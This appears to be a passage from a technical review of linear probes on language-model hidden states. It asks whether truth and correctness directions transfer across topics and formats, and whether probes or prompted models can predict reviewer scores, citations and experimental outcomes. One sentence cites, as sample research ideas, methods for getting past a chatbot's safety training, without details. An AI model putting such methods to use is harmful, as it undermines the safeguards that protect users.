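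If probes work the same way on research papers as on essays, a probe trained on one field may work on another mostly by picking up features of the writing. A baseline that used only length, spelling and vocabulary would help show whether this is true for essays. Chi and colleagues mainly compare their probes with earlier grading systems, so it's also unclear how much better a probe would do if it were trained on essays answering the same question as the ones it grades.

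### Is there a general direction for truth?

Researchers disagree about whether probes trained on factual statements transfer. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and reported that the probes also worked on other topics and sentence structures. But Levinstein and Herrmann showed that the probes from another early study failed on statements containing "not".

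In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed that truth occupies two directions instead of one. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the hidden state that depends on truth is then:

τg + τpq

The direction g separates true from false in every statement. The direction q does so for ordinary statements, but points the wrong way for negated ones. A probe trained only on ordinary statements can't tell the two apart and learns g + q. On a negated statement, where the truth-related part is τ(g − q), its score is:

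(g + q) · τ(g − q) = τ(|g|² − |q|²)

The probe therefore works on negated statements if g is longer than q, and gets them backwards if q is longer.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found both cases in one model, Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, q accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and g for about 10%. As the formula predicts, probes from the early layers were nearly perfect on ordinary statements and almost always wrong on negated ones, with an AUROC close to 0. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, q and g each accounted for about 33%. By the middle layers, g dominated and the probes worked on both kinds of statement. Researchers who looked at only one layer could therefore have concluded either that truth has a general direction or that it does not, depending on the layer.

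Transfer may also depend on the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesized that success depends more on the model than on the probe, and tested transfer to negated statements on Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. According to Poulis and colleagues, the paper found strong transfer across simple logical changes and weaker transfer to question sets such as TriviaQA. But the paper's standard for success was low, because it counted any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level.

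*How High Is 0.6?* checks how far wording alone can explain Marks and Tegmark's results:

| Training statements | Test statements | Words only | Probe, 13 billion parameters | Probe, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish-English translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

Wording can't explain the results in the first row, so the probes must have learned something that number comparisons and translations share. The second row shows a failure to transfer. A classifier that is wrong every time has learned a consistent rule, perhaps that a statement is true if it opens with a large number. That rule always gives the wrong answer when "larger" becomes "smaller". The probe on the smaller model seems to have learned nearly the same rule. Training on both kinds of comparison rules out this shortcut, which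 may be why the probes in the first row transferred so well.

### Subject, difficulty and format

A probe can work better on a new topic than on harder problems within the same topic. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, and it had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple statements about cities. But a probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

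There may have been little to transfer in that last case, since even a probe trained on three-operation sums reached only 0.59 in one version of the experiment. Counting is a clearer example of failed transfer. One probe was trained on statements that count over two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." Its AUROC on five-city lists was 0.57, while a probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. The model can check a two-city list by looking up two facts, but it has to keep count for the longer lists. The five-city statements are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect of length.

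When the prompt began with the question "Is the following correct?", the probe directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to those found without it, at least in the early and middle layers. The question also improved transfer from single sums to simple facts, raising the AUROC from 0.96 to 1.0. Anyone who trains a probe with one prompt therefore needs to test it again before using it with another.

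Azizian and colleagues give the strongest evidence against a general direction for correct answers. Their probes transferred well between three sets of general-knowledge questions, but not to or from biology or mathematics. When they trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, accuracy fell substantially whichever dataset they held out. They then combined the six other probes' directions in a weighted sum, using labels from the seventh dataset to choose the weights. The combination still did worse than a probe trained directly on the seventh dataset, so the right direction was not just a mixture of the others.

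Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, tested transfer with multiple-choice questions. For each of 50 science questions, they subtracted the wrong answers' average hidden state from the right answer's, then averaged the differences to get a direction. To answer a new question, they picked the option whose hidden state lay furthest along that direction. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, over picking the option the model gave the highest probability.

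| Test questions | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, as in training | +24.3 | +20.3 | +6.3 |
| Biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| Chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| World history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |

The science direction helped more with world history than with chemistry in all three models, so how similar two subjects seem is a poor guide to transfer. A direction learned from TruthfulQA's own questions gained 38 to 45 points on that benchmark, far more than the science direction did. Some of that gain could come from wording, if the true answers are phrased more cautiously than the popular misconceptions.

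The method works poorly on HellaSwag even without a change of topic, so failed transfer doesn't fully explain the losses there. A direction learned from HellaSwag itself raised Qwen's score by 6.4 points but lowered Gemma's by 4.7 and Llama's by 16.4.

Armstrong and colleagues also had a model write five answers to each TriviaQA question and used the science direction to choose among them. Accuracy was 35.3%, slightly below the 36.0% the model got without the direction. Picking a correct answer whenever there was one would have given 46.7%. They attribute the poor result to the format of the answers, which were longer and more free-form than the short options in the training questions, but they haven't tested whether matching the format solves the problem. A probe trained on abstracts might have similar trouble with an idea described in two informal sentences.

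### What the angle between two directions can tell us

Azizian et al. and Armstrong et al. both explain failed transfer by the angle between directions. They argue that if the direction for biology is at right angles to the one for mathematics, the model must represent correctness differently in the two subjects. The angles they measured are weaker evidence for this than their argument implies.

Azizian and colleagues found mostly cosines below 0.5, which they describe as nearly orthogonal. But the hidden states had 3,584 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large almost always have a cosine between −0.05 and 0.05, so a cosine of 0.4 would be a lot of overlap. The cosine also explained only about a third of the variation in how well their probes transferred.

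Noise can make two directions look unrelated too. Suppose two datasets share the same true direction v, and each probe finds v plus some random error, e₁ or e₂. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the errors are almost at right angles to v and to each other. If both errors have length |e|, the cosine comes to:

|v|² / (|v|² + |e|²)

With errors three times as long as v, the cosine is 1/10, even though the true directions are identical.

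This may have happened with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Armstrong and colleagues report a cosine below 0.16 between its science and biology directions, yet the science direction raised its accuracy on biology by 20.4 points, while the biology direction did not raise it. They had only 10 to 30 training questions for each subject like biology, and think these were too few and too ambiguous. A simple check would be to train two probes on separate halves of one dataset and measure how high their cosine is when only the sample differs.

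Noise can't explain all the differences between directions, because Poulis and colleagues found that differently worded requests to judge a statement gave very similar directions, while leaving out the request gave a different one. But testing a probe on another topic is a more direct way to find out whether it works there than measuring the angle between two directions.

### Research ideas from fourteen areas

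Xu and colleagues compared their probe's average score with the reviewers' average in each of the 14 areas ICLR had sorted its papers into. The two averages were within 10% of each other in all but three areas. The last column of the table shows what the difference would have been if the probe had given every paper a 5.25, the probe's overall average.

| Area | Papers | Reviewers' average | Probe's average | Difference | Same score for every paper |
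|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 86 | 6.12 | 5.33 | 12.9% | 14.2% |
| Neuroscience and cognitive science | 23 | 6.07 | 5.11 | 15.7% | 13.5% |
| Infrastructure | 18 | 5.96 | 5.21 | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| All 14 areas | 1,807 | 5.53 | 5.25 | 5.1% | 5.1% |

They suspect the probe overfitted to the other areas, where papers are more often about learning and optimisation, and recommend training a separate probe for each area. The table gives little support for this. Reviewers rated these three areas most highly, and a probe whose scores stay close to the middle will underestimate any highly rated group. Giving every paper the same score would have produced nearly the same differences.

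The breakdown is more useful for checking whether the probe had simply learned which areas score well. Covariance measures how far two sets of scores rise and fall together. Multiplying the probe's correlation of 0.34 by the spread of the reviewers' scores and of its own gives a rough figure for all papers:

0.34 × 1.43 × 1.06 ≈ 0.52

The same calculation on the area averages, weighted by the number of papers, gives about 0.014. So only about 3% of the agreement between the probe and the reviewers comes from differences between areas, and the rest from differences between papers in the same area. Even predicting each paper's score from its area's exact average rating would give a correlation of only about 0.15 with the reviewers' scores.

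Narrower topics could still skew the probe's results. Deep learning, the largest area, has 527 papers, and reviewers may have favoured some fashionable subjects within it.

The breakdown by area is also close to a transfer test. The probe appears to have trained on about 95 papers. If the areas were represented in proportion, only about one of those was on neuroscience and one on infrastructure. The probe's correlation with reviewers within those two areas would have shown how well it works on topics it had barely trained on, but Xu and colleagues give only averages, and 18 or 23 papers would be too few anyway. Reinforcement learning would be a better area to leave out of training, because its 232 papers are enough to estimate the correlation to within about 0.13.

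Neither study of research ideas tests a probe on another discipline. Xu and colleagues call such transfer an open question and plan to include the exact and social sciences in future work. If a probe trained on reviews from a machine-learning conference failed in biology or history, the hidden states might lack the information, or reviewers in those fields might have different standards. Training a second probe on the new discipline's own reviews would show which explanation was right.

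## Does a high score mean the idea will work?

A high score from a probe trained on reviews is at best weak evidence that an idea will work. Reviewers' scores correlate with citation counts, but only slightly in the largest samples of accepted papers. No one appears to have trained a probe on the results of testing ideas. Language models prompted or fine-tuned to predict such results can do better than chance, but most of the evidence for this comes from machine-learning benchmarks.

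### What a probe inherits from its labels

A probe can average out random noise in its labels, but it also learns any consistent bias in them. Suppose a review score has three parts:

score = merit + taste + noise

Merit is whatever makes the idea good, taste is anything else that reviewers consistently like, such as a fashionable topic, and noise is the luck of which reviewers a paper gets. A probe can't predict luck from the text, so at best it learns merit plus taste. If a score is the sum of these three parts, and they are independent and vary equally, its correlation with merit is 1/√3, or 0.58. A probe that predicts merit plus taste perfectly has a correlation of 1/√2, or 0.71. That probe predicts merit better than the scores it was trained on, but training on more papers won't raise its correlation above 0.71, because the scores don't separate merit from taste.

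*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) estimates that the average score of an ICLR 2025 paper has a reliability of 0.66, so about a third of the variation in those averages is noise from the choice of reviewers. The taste component is harder to estimate because it requires a second measure of merit. Researchers have used citations and experimental results.

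| Label | What it records | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' scores | What a few experts thought of the finished paper | Taste and noise |
| Later citations | How often other researchers mention the work | Take years to arrive, and favour popular fields and well-known authors |
| Measured results | Whether a method beat another on chosen benchmarks | Expensive, and leave out importance and anything a benchmark can't test |

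### What do reviewers reward?

Reviewers often rate aspects of a paper separately before giving an overall score. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* found that impact and clarity correlated most strongly with the overall score. But a clear paper can describe an idea that doesn't work.

In *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science and Society*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for criteria that reviewers apply without mentioning them. From 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences, they drew 5,000 pairs in which one paper had scored much higher than the other. A language model proposed five reasons for the difference and checked each one against every pair. It then proposed five more for the pairs still unexplained. After four rounds, the 20 reasons covered 97% of the pairs.

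The model began with conventional reasons such as theoretical rigour. Its later reasons, which explained more of the pairs, were about storytelling and how the paper connected its work to other research. Reviewers' comments correlated moderately (0.49) with the model's conventional ideas of good science. Their correlation with the criteria that best explained the scores was −0.14, so reviewers seem to reward good positioning more than their comments suggest.

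This doesn't prove that reviewers reward taste, because researchers with a strong idea may find it easier to tell a good story about why it matters. A language model also judged which paper told the better story from summaries that another model wrote, so the finding is more about how a paper presents its contribution than about the quality of its prose.

### Do well-reviewed papers get more citations?

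The answer depends heavily on which papers are in the sample. The first three rows of the table come from Huang and Zhou, and the others from *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*.

| Papers | Number | Correlation between review scores and citations |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025, sampled across the range of scores | 126 | 0.57 |
| The accepted papers among them | 74 | 0.43 |
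| The rejected papers among them | 34 | 0.41 |
| ICLR 2018–2023, accepted | 4,920 | 0.15 |
| NeurIPS 2021–2023, accepted | 7,801 | 0.09 to 0.10 |

The studies use different kinds of correlation, but the sampling probably matters more. Huang and Zhou took up to 30 papers from each score level, so very bad and very good papers were far more common than in a normal year. Their scores had a standard deviation of 2.16, while the reliability figures imply about 1.2 for ICLR 2025 as a whole. With u as the ratio of the narrower spread to the wider one, here about 0.55, the usual correction is:

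r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

This lowers 0.57 to about 0.35. Some of the remaining 0.35 could be an effect of the scores themselves, since acceptance at a major conference brings a paper more attention.

We can use this figure to estimate how well a probe score predicts citations. Xu and colleagues' probe had a correlation of 0.34 with review scores. If it predicts citations only through review scores, its correlation with citations would be about 0.34 × 0.35, or 0.12. With that correlation, the probe would pick the more cited of two papers about 54% of the time.

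The probe could still be linked to citations in another way, and Huang and Zhou found a possible example with a prompted model. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, judge papers in five ways from their titles and abstracts. They compared three of these methods with reviewers' scores on all 11,513 scored submissions to ICLR 2025, and the highest correlation was 0.20. The comparison with citations used only the 126 papers. The last column below excludes whatever the reviewers' scores already predict.

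| Method | With reviewers' scores | With citations | With citations, controlling for reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' average | – | 0.568 | – |
| Model rates five papers together | 0.242 | 0.380 | 0.304 |
| Model compares papers in pairs | 0.353 | 0.308 | 0.140 |
| Model rates one paper at a time | 0.293 | 0.238 | 0.090 |

No method matched the reviewers. But rating five papers together was an exception in another way, because it kept a clear correlation after the control. If that method had predicted citations only through its agreement with reviewers, we would expect a correlation of 0.242 × 0.568, or 0.14, instead of 0.38. The partial correlation makes the same comparison:

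(0.380 − 0.242 × 0.568) / √((1 − 0.242²)(1 − 0.568²)) = 0.304

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.46, so the exception is probably not due to chance, although Huang and Zhou call it only a direction worth testing. The model's representations may reflect merit that the reviewers missed, but they may also reflect which topics were popular, which would help predict citations whatever the quality of the work.

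### Training on citations instead

Researchers can avoid relying on reviewers' taste by training on citations. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* does this with something close to a probe, a small neural network trained on the output of SPECTER2. SPECTER2 is a model that converts scientific text into lists of numbers, and it is left unchanged during training. It doesn't write text, so it can't be asked for a verdict to compare with the network's prediction. On papers about language technology, the predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.50 with citations when the network was given the title and abstract, and 0.37 when it was given only the research hypothesis. The hypothesis alone therefore contains some information about future citations, but part of that could again be the popularity of the topic.

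*ReviewGuard* (Rasool, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model to give higher ratings to papers that later drew more citations. The paper tested the model on the 1,000 most cited papers that a conference had rejected and another venue later published. The model's ratings correlated with citations at 0.776, compared with 0.492 for the human reviewers' ratings.

The correlation of 0.492 for human reviewers is hard to reconcile with the rest of the data. Rasool and colleagues divided the papers into ten groups by citations, and the reviewers' average rating was only 0.26 higher in the most cited group (5.32) than in the least cited (5.06). If the ratings had a standard deviation of one point, a correlation of 0.492 would imply a difference of about 1.7. Rasool and colleagues also report that their model gave 10.2% of the high-impact papers at least a 7, compared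 with 1.8% for the reviewers. But the model's ratings averaged almost a point higher, so it would have given more papers at least a 7 even if it were no better at identifying the high-impact ones.

### Which of two ideas will win?

A high citation count doesn't show that an idea works, and reviewers usually see a paper's results before they score it. A more direct test is to predict an experiment's result before anyone runs it. The studies that have tried this use the written answers of prompted or fine-tuned models, so none of them tests a probe.

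In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models two ideas with the same goal, such as two ways to get past a chatbot's safety training, and asked which would do better on more benchmarks. The ideas and results came from published papers. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* used 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, including 869 for testing. An ICLR abstract, *Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas*, has the same number of pairs and the same accuracies, so it describes the same study, not a replication.

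Both studies tested each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the right idea both times. Random guessing would score 25%. A model that always picked the same idea in both orders, but did no better than chance at picking the right one, would score 50%.

| Test pairs | Prompted model | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,585 from published papers | GPT-4.1: 52% | GPT-4.1: 77% |
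| 869 from language leaderboards | GPT-5: 61% | Qwen3-8B: 77% |
| 705 from other fields, such as molecular property prediction | GPT-5: 46% | Qwen3-8B: 49% |

The last row suggests that the gains from fine-tuning may not transfer well to other fields. The leaderboard study split its 11,488 pairs so that training and test ideas came from similar years, and the models' pretraining data could have included text about many of the results. On the 705 pairs, which came from recent papers in other fields, the model fine-tuned on language benchmarks did only slightly better than GPT-5.

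Published pairs may also contain clues about which idea won. Authors usually publish a method because it beat the alternatives, so a model could learn to pick winners by recognising how papers describe their own methods. Wen and colleagues tested for this kind of shortcut and found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing idea also had little effect. They then tested 289 other shortcuts suggested by a language model. Accuracy averaged 81.3% when the shortcut favoured the winner and 68.5% when it didn't. Features such as complexity therefore had some influence on the model's predictions, but those predictions were usually right even when the features favoured the wrong idea.

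Wen and colleagues also compared their system with 25 experts on 45 pairs. The system was right on 29 pairs, and the majority vote of five experts was right on 22. This difference could be due to chance. The best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, was right on 27.

The most realistic test used 33 pairs based on unpublished ideas. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea, and the system was right on 21 pairs, or 63.6%. For a proportion p from n cases, the Wilson 95% confidence interval, with z = 1.96, is:

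(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The system got 21 of 33 predictions about new ideas right, or 63.6%. The 95% confidence interval (Wilson) runs from 46.6% to 77.8%, so the system may be no better than a coin toss on new ideas, or as good as it was on published ones.

Each of these pairs consisted of a new idea and its baseline, the existing method it was meant to improve on. If most of the new ideas failed to beat their baselines, always picking the baseline might have done just as well. We would need to know how many new ideas succeeded before giving the system much credit for the 63.6%.

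### How large will the effect be?

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models on a harder question. Three models proposed and implemented 288 changes to working machine-learning programs. Five models then predicted each new score from the original program, its score, the idea and the changed code. R² is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual changes in score.

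| Model | R² | Right about better or worse | Actual change for each point of predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.62 |

The last column is calculated from the study's figures, and it changes one of its conclusions. Bansal and colleagues report that all the models underestimate large changes, because the slope of the predicted changes against the actual ones was below 1, at 0.61 for Opus 5.5. But someone choosing an experiment knows the prediction and wants the result, which requires the slope in the other direction. The two slopes multiply to R²:

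slope of actual on predicted = 0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80

When Opus 5.5 predicts an improvement of one point, we should expect about 0.8 points. The models underestimate the largest effects, but on average they predict effects that are too large.

The 82% also comes from an unusual set of ideas. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of them to make the program worse, so that outcomes would vary widely. A model that recognised likely harmful changes would often get the direction of the effect right. Ranking ideas that all aim to help is probably harder. The eight tasks were also past public competitions, so the models may have read about what worked in them.

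Predicting which solution will work better can save experiments, even when the predictions are only modestly accurate. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) had models pick the better of two machine-learning solutions before running either. Across 18,438 pairs, DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.5% of the time, compared with 50.8% for always choosing the more complex solution.

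In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) used such choices to guide an automated research agent. At each step, the agent proposed 15 candidate programs, and a language model selected one to run. The agent's average score on 20 tasks was 0.684 with random selection and 0.711 with the model's selections. Running every candidate and keeping the one that did best in validation gave 0.748, so the model achieved about 40% of the possible gain over random selection without running any extra candidates. When the model could run small pilot experiments first, the score rose to 0.729, or 70% of that gain.

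### Experiments in the natural sciences

Models usually fail to predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered between 14% and 26% correctly, and experts answered about 20% correctly. Many questions require a number or an explanation, so these percentages aren't comparable with accuracy at choosing between two ideas.

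The experts were much better than the models at knowing when they could predict a result. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered impossible to answer without the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered most feasible. The most feasible group must have been at most about a fifth of the questions, because the experts' overall accuracy was only 20%. The models were right about 20% of the time however feasible they rated the question. Yet they did better on questions the experts rated as feasible, so they could answer some of the predictable questions but couldn't tell which questions were predictable.

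A probe might help here, because probes have often predicted a model's success on factual questions better than its stated confidence did. No one appears to have tried this on forecasts of experimental results.

### A probe trained on results

The closest existing probes are trained on whether a model's own work succeeded. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), like Di Cicco, uses a probe to predict whether a model's first program will pass its tests. Passing a test is a measured result, but it shows whether the model can solve a given problem, not whether a new method will beat an old one.

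*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) studies longer tasks. It records an AI agent's hidden states after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns and trains linear probes to predict whether the run will succeed. It keeps all runs of the same task in either the training set or the test set, so a probe can't succeed by memorizing which tasks were hard. A study of research ideas would need to group ideas that share a goal in the same way.

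The data for such a study already exist. Bansal and colleagues have released their 288 ideas with measured changes, although 288 is a small number for training a probe. Foster and colleagues collected 1,000 pairs of candidate programs with known scores, and their agent uses a Qwen model whose hidden states researchers can record. A probe on those hidden states could choose among the 15 candidates in place of the model, and the result would show directly whether the hidden states contain more information about success than the model's stated choice does.

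### Merit or taste?

The case for using reviewers' scores as a stand-in for merit is that reviewers can judge things no benchmark measures. They can notice an unfair comparison, recognise that a small gain solves an important problem, or assess a theoretical paper with no experiments. In Huang and Zhou's sample, reviewers' scores also predicted citations among accepted and rejected papers separately, so the scores contain information beyond whether a paper was accepted. Scores also exist for tens of thousands of papers, unlike measured results.

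One reason to treat the scores as a record of taste is that they weakly predict citations among accepted papers in the larger samples. But citations have their own biases, so the weak correlation could come from flaws in either measure. The storytelling result suggests that reviewers reward presentation, but it doesn't distinguish the effect of presentation from that of merit. The experts got 22 of 45 answers right, which is more direct evidence that experienced researchers struggle to predict which method will win, though the sample is small.

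The scores separate very weak papers from very strong ones reasonably well, but they are a poor guide for choosing among papers that are all good enough to accept. Someone with a list of plausible ideas and the budget to try only a few has to make the second kind of choice.

A probe trained on abstracts may also misjudge ideas that no one has tried. An abstract usually reports how well the method worked, and the reviewers knew those results when they gave their scores. The probe may therefore have learned to recognise reports of success, which a proposal doesn't have. Researchers could test how much this matters by deleting the sentences about results from each abstract, then retraining and testing the probe on the remaining text.
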